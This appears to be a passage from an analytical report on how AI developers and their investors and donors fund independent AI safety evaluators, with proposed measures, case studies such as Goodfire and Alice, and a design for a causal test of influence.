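Official filings fill some of these gaps. An American start-up that sells shares privately usually has to file a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form gives the amount sold and names the firm's directors, but does not list the buyers. It can therefore reveal an unannounced funding round, and sometimes an investor with a board seat.

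Developers' own filings are less helpful, because listed companies only have to report what matters to their shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned, although the stake was worth an estimated $135 billion to $160 billion. Google's stake in Anthropic, about 14%, became known through court documents. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found a deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, in a press release from the cloud company CoreWeave but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings. Since filings can omit sums this large, the absence of a $1 million stake in a testing firm from a developer's filings is no evidence that the developer doesn't hold one.

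Databases such as Crunchbase and PitchBook combine announcements, filings and information from companies. They save time, but they give no figure for funding rounds of undisclosed size, so a total that ignores this counts those rounds as zero. A category search may also miss firms that have closed. Suppose developers backed ten firms in 2024 and four have since shut down. Someone who searches for active firms in 2026 will find only the other six and might conclude that developers' money keeps firms in business. It is safer to start from a list made in 2024 and find out what happened to every firm on it.

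The totals in ready-made lists need checking. New Market Pitch ranks Lightspeed Venture Partners as the field's most active investor, with five deals worth $102 million, but the five rounds in its table add up to $235 million. Even the correct total would not show how much Lightspeed invested, because it includes money from every investor in those rounds. New Market Pitch also warns that its ranking may underrepresent investors who often join rounds as minority participants. AI developers usually invest this way.

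Free computing credits should be recorded in a separate column. They cost a developer less than their list price, so the value to record depends on the question. The developer's cost shows how generous it has been, and the list price is what the evaluator would have to pay if the credits stopped.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) suggests separating resources by whether the evaluator controls them for the whole funded period or the provider can withdraw them at will. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so. A $100,000 grant and $100,000 in credits can therefore look identical in a total but leave the evaluator with quite different amounts of freedom, though even the grant gives security only until it ends.

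### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' share of capital | Developers' payments divided by everything the firm has raised | Investors' individual payments are usually secret |
| Share of rounds joined | Rounds with a developer among the investors, divided by all rounds | A tiny payment counts as much as a huge one |
| Customer concentration | Square each customer's share of revenue and add the results | Small firms rarely publish revenue by customer |
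| Investor overlap | Investors that also own part of a developer, divided by all named investors | It ignores the size of each holding |
| Fate after two years | Record whether the firm is independent, sold to its investor, sold to someone else, or closed | It misses changes inside a firm that stays independent |

The New Market Pitch list gives a first estimate of how often developers take part in deals. Google's Gradient Ventures invested in two of the 33 deals (6%), those of Truth Systems and Vijil, which both sell safeguards for AI. All investors together put $21 million into these two rounds, so Gradient's investment in them was at most 2.6% of the $817 million. The 6% is a minimum for developers as a whole, because the list doesn't name every investor.

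An assessment should also cover all of a firm's funding rounds. The security firm WitnessAI announced $58 million in new funding in early 2026 and named no large AI developer among the investors. But Google Ventures had co-led its previous round, of $27.5 million, in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026). Sound Ventures, which led the new round, was an early investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

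Customer concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of each customer's share of revenue, is close to zero when a firm has many small customers and reaches 1 when it has only one. A testing firm that earns a quarter of its revenue from each of four developers scores 0.25. If one developer provides 70% and the other three 10% each, the score is 0.52. Outsiders seldom have the revenue figures, so they may have to count how many developers name the firm in their system cards. That count shows how widely developers use the firm, but not whether one of them provides most of its revenue.

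Two years is long enough for an investor to buy a firm or lose interest, but short enough that people still remember what the firm was like before. Goodfire reached that point in August 2026 as an independent company, and RunSybil won't reach it until March 2028. An assessment also needs to compare what happens to these firms with what happens to firms no developer invested in. Promptfoo's best-known investors were ordinary venture firms, yet OpenAI announced that it would buy the company eight months after its last round.

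### Goodfire's two numbers

Goodfire's three announced rounds, of $7 million, $50 million and $150 million, total $207 million. Anthropic's $1 million investment is about 0.5% of that. Anthropic joined one of the three rounds directly, or two if we count the Anthology Fund's part in the first.

Goodfire named nine investors in its February 2026 round. Four of them, or 44%, also appear in a Reuters list of Anthropic's main investors, carried by KSL. They are Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The share has risen with each round.

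| Goodfire's round | Named investors, apart from Anthropic | Those already known to have invested in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 7 | 1 (Menlo) |
| April 2025 | 6 | 2 (Menlo, Lightspeed) |
| February 2026 | 9 | 4 (Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Schmidt) |

The names for the first two rounds come from Deng and from Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*.

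The 0.5% suggests that Anthropic's own shares give it almost no power over Goodfire. The 44% suggests that several of Goodfire's other owners would gain if Anthropic did well. Suppose a venture firm has $2 billion in Anthropic and $50 million in Goodfire. A decision that raised Anthropic's value by 0.1% and cut Goodfire's by 3% would earn the firm $2 million and lose it $1.5 million, so the firm would gain by supporting it.

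But neither number establishes whether anyone has influenced Goodfire. Anthropic might have negotiated rights to information along with its tiny stake. The shared investors might never discuss one company with the other, and any director they appoint has a legal duty to Goodfire.

Lightspeed led Goodfire's first round seven months before it led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in March 2025. This timing also doesn't fit the idea that investors backed Goodfire to help Anthropic. The same investor can end up backing both a small firm and a large developer without any change at the small firm. Sequoia Capital was a lead investor in Irregular in 2025, and Reuters dates Sequoia's large investments in Anthropic to 2026.

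Some overlap is almost inevitable, because a few firms control most of the venture capital. Five firms raised 73.1% of the new money committed to American venture funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). To decide whether 44% is unusual, we would need the same figure for start-ups of similar size outside AI safety.

### Donors who own shares in developers

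Non-profit evaluators have no shareholders, but their donors may own part of a developer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first institutional funding round in 2021. He also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to AI safety groups, and METR lists those recommendations among its funding sources.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same Anthropic round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient has given Epoch AI at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

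The donors also overlap with one another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's science charity) among FAR.AI's main supporters.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) can be used to estimate roughly how much money has such ties. Its table of 13 funders adds up to about $1.85 billion in expected giving for 2026. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation (which owns a large stake in OpenAI), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences account for 72% of that total. This share is approximate because some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice. It also doesn't mean the money came from AI, since most of Coefficient's comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

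Critics worry that donors will prefer evaluators who don't threaten the value of their shares. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes a forum user who expects donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It also reports a complaint by Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, that Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, won't fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A campaign to halt AI development differs from a testing organisation in many ways, so a rejected application is weak evidence of bias.

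The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for checking AI will increasingly rise and fall with the value of AI companies. The founders and staff of Anthropic, together with the OpenAI Foundation, may have about $370 billion to give away. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion, or $18.5 billion if their shares halved in value. The cuts could come just as struggling developers were tempted to save money on safety.

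Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered some of this criticism in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said that Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, that governments move too slowly, and that their AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He also said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His argument gives donors a good reason to fund evaluators, but their holdings could still affect which evaluators they choose.

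Tuna and Moskovitz have tried to reduce that risk. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, later estimated at $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tuna said this would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple no longer stand to profit personally, but a rise in Anthropic's valuation still gives them more to donate.

Coefficient Giving has a stricter rule for the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it now invests in. By default, it will give its shares in them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is a better solution because the charity has no influence over who evaluates AI. Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also requires staff who recommend grants to disclose their financial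 interests, and Coefficient may take them off a case. But the policy does not cover the holdings of Coefficient's donors.

Evaluators can also limit the funding they accept. METR's founder once wrote, in a forum post under the name elizabethbarnes, that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, with some restrictions. METR now refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. That rule would block $1,000 from an Anthropic engineer but not a large grant from an Anthropic shareholder who works elsewhere.

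Donor ties between AI developers and evaluators may soon become more important. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the company's listing value of around $1.5 trillion. Any evaluator that took money from the fund would have a donor whose wealth depended on Anthropic.

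### Firms with other kinds of money

Alice, a red-teaming company, raised $140 million in August 2026. The round would score zero on the first two measures because none of its eleven named investors was an AI developer. None is on Reuters' list of Anthropic's main investors either. But AI developers are important to Alice as customers. Alice (2026) reported that it works with eight of the ten leading AI labs and is approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue. If AI labs provided only a tenth of that revenue, they would be paying Alice about $10 million a year, about ten times what Anthropic invested in Goodfire.

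Alice is also difficult to classify. It started in 2018 as ActiveFence, tracking fraud and extremism on large online platforms, and still serves companies such as TikTok. Counting the whole $140 million as investment in AI safety tooling would overstate the total, but the company hasn't said how it will divide the money.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has taken public money instead. The Canadian and German governments are giving it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit. It will use the money to develop Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor and restrain other AI systems. LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures".

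Public funding avoids developers' influence, but governments have their own aims. Canada's AI minister described the funding for LawZero as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity and build AI "on Canadian terms". A government that wants a national champion may be reluctant to hear that its project isn't working, so an assessment of LawZero should also record how long the funding lasts and who can cancel it.

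### Totals for the whole field

The quarterly figures on New Market Pitch's list of deals add up to $544 million in 28 deals for 2025. Its *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* gives about $626 million in 25 deals, up from $369 million in 2024. The latter includes Goodfire, which may explain part of the difference. Both totals are plausible as rough estimates, but neither is precise enough to show a small year-to-year change.

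Growth rates are even more sensitive to individual deals. According to the list of deals, firms raised 244% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Without LMArena's round, the increase is 55%.

Grants are separate from venture investment. The funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million in 2025, and the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would be more than three times that. These grants pay for research, training and policy work as well as tools, so adding them to the venture total would not give the size of the tooling industry.

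Even a single funder's total can be uncertain. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million, combining two of its funds. Coefficient's public database shows $324 million for its AI fund, while Coefficient has said it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, isn't in the database.

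Figures from investors need more care still. Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* reports record funding for "safety tech", a broader industry that mainly protects people from harm online. Readers could easily mistake this figure for a total for AI safety. Paladin commissioned the research and invests in the industry, so it benefits if others expect the growth to continue. Forecasts of market size are weaker evidence than any of these totals because they predict sales, not investment, and often come from companies that sell market reports or own shares in the firms concerned.

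### What a causal test would need

These measures describe where the money goes, but because of the selection problem they can't show that it changed a firm.

A proper test would match each firm that took developer money with one that didn't but sells the same kind of product and has about the same age, staff and earlier funding. Irregular and Gray Swan would make a fair pair because both test models for developers, but no large developer is known to own part of either. Goodfire did take developer money, but it would be hard to match because few other companies sell interpretability tools.

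The test would also need records from before and after each investment. Researchers could count, every three months for a year on either side, each firm's publications, the developers that use it, and the staff who leave for a developer. Negotiations can change a firm's behaviour early, so the "before" period should end several months before the announcement. Developers invested at different times between 2024 and 2026, which helps separate the effects of investment from those of events that affect every firm. If every firm gains customers after the same new law, for example, the law is the likely cause.

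The biggest obstacle is the small number of cases. Suppose 10% of ordinary safety firms lose their independence within two years, and a developer's investment raises that to 25%. Researchers would need about 100 firms with developer money and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the investment raised the risk to 50%, they would need about 20 of each. With only the six known firms and six matched firms without developer money, three sales in the first group and none in the second could easily be luck. If investment had no effect and three of the twelve firms were sold, all three would be in the same group 18% of the time.

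The Anthology Fund could allow a better comparison if Menlo Ventures has kept its assessments of applicants. Researchers could compare the start-ups that barely got in with those that barely missed out, since the two groups should be similar apart from the fund's support. But few of the fund's companies work on safety, so the results would mostly show the fund's effect on AI start-ups in general.
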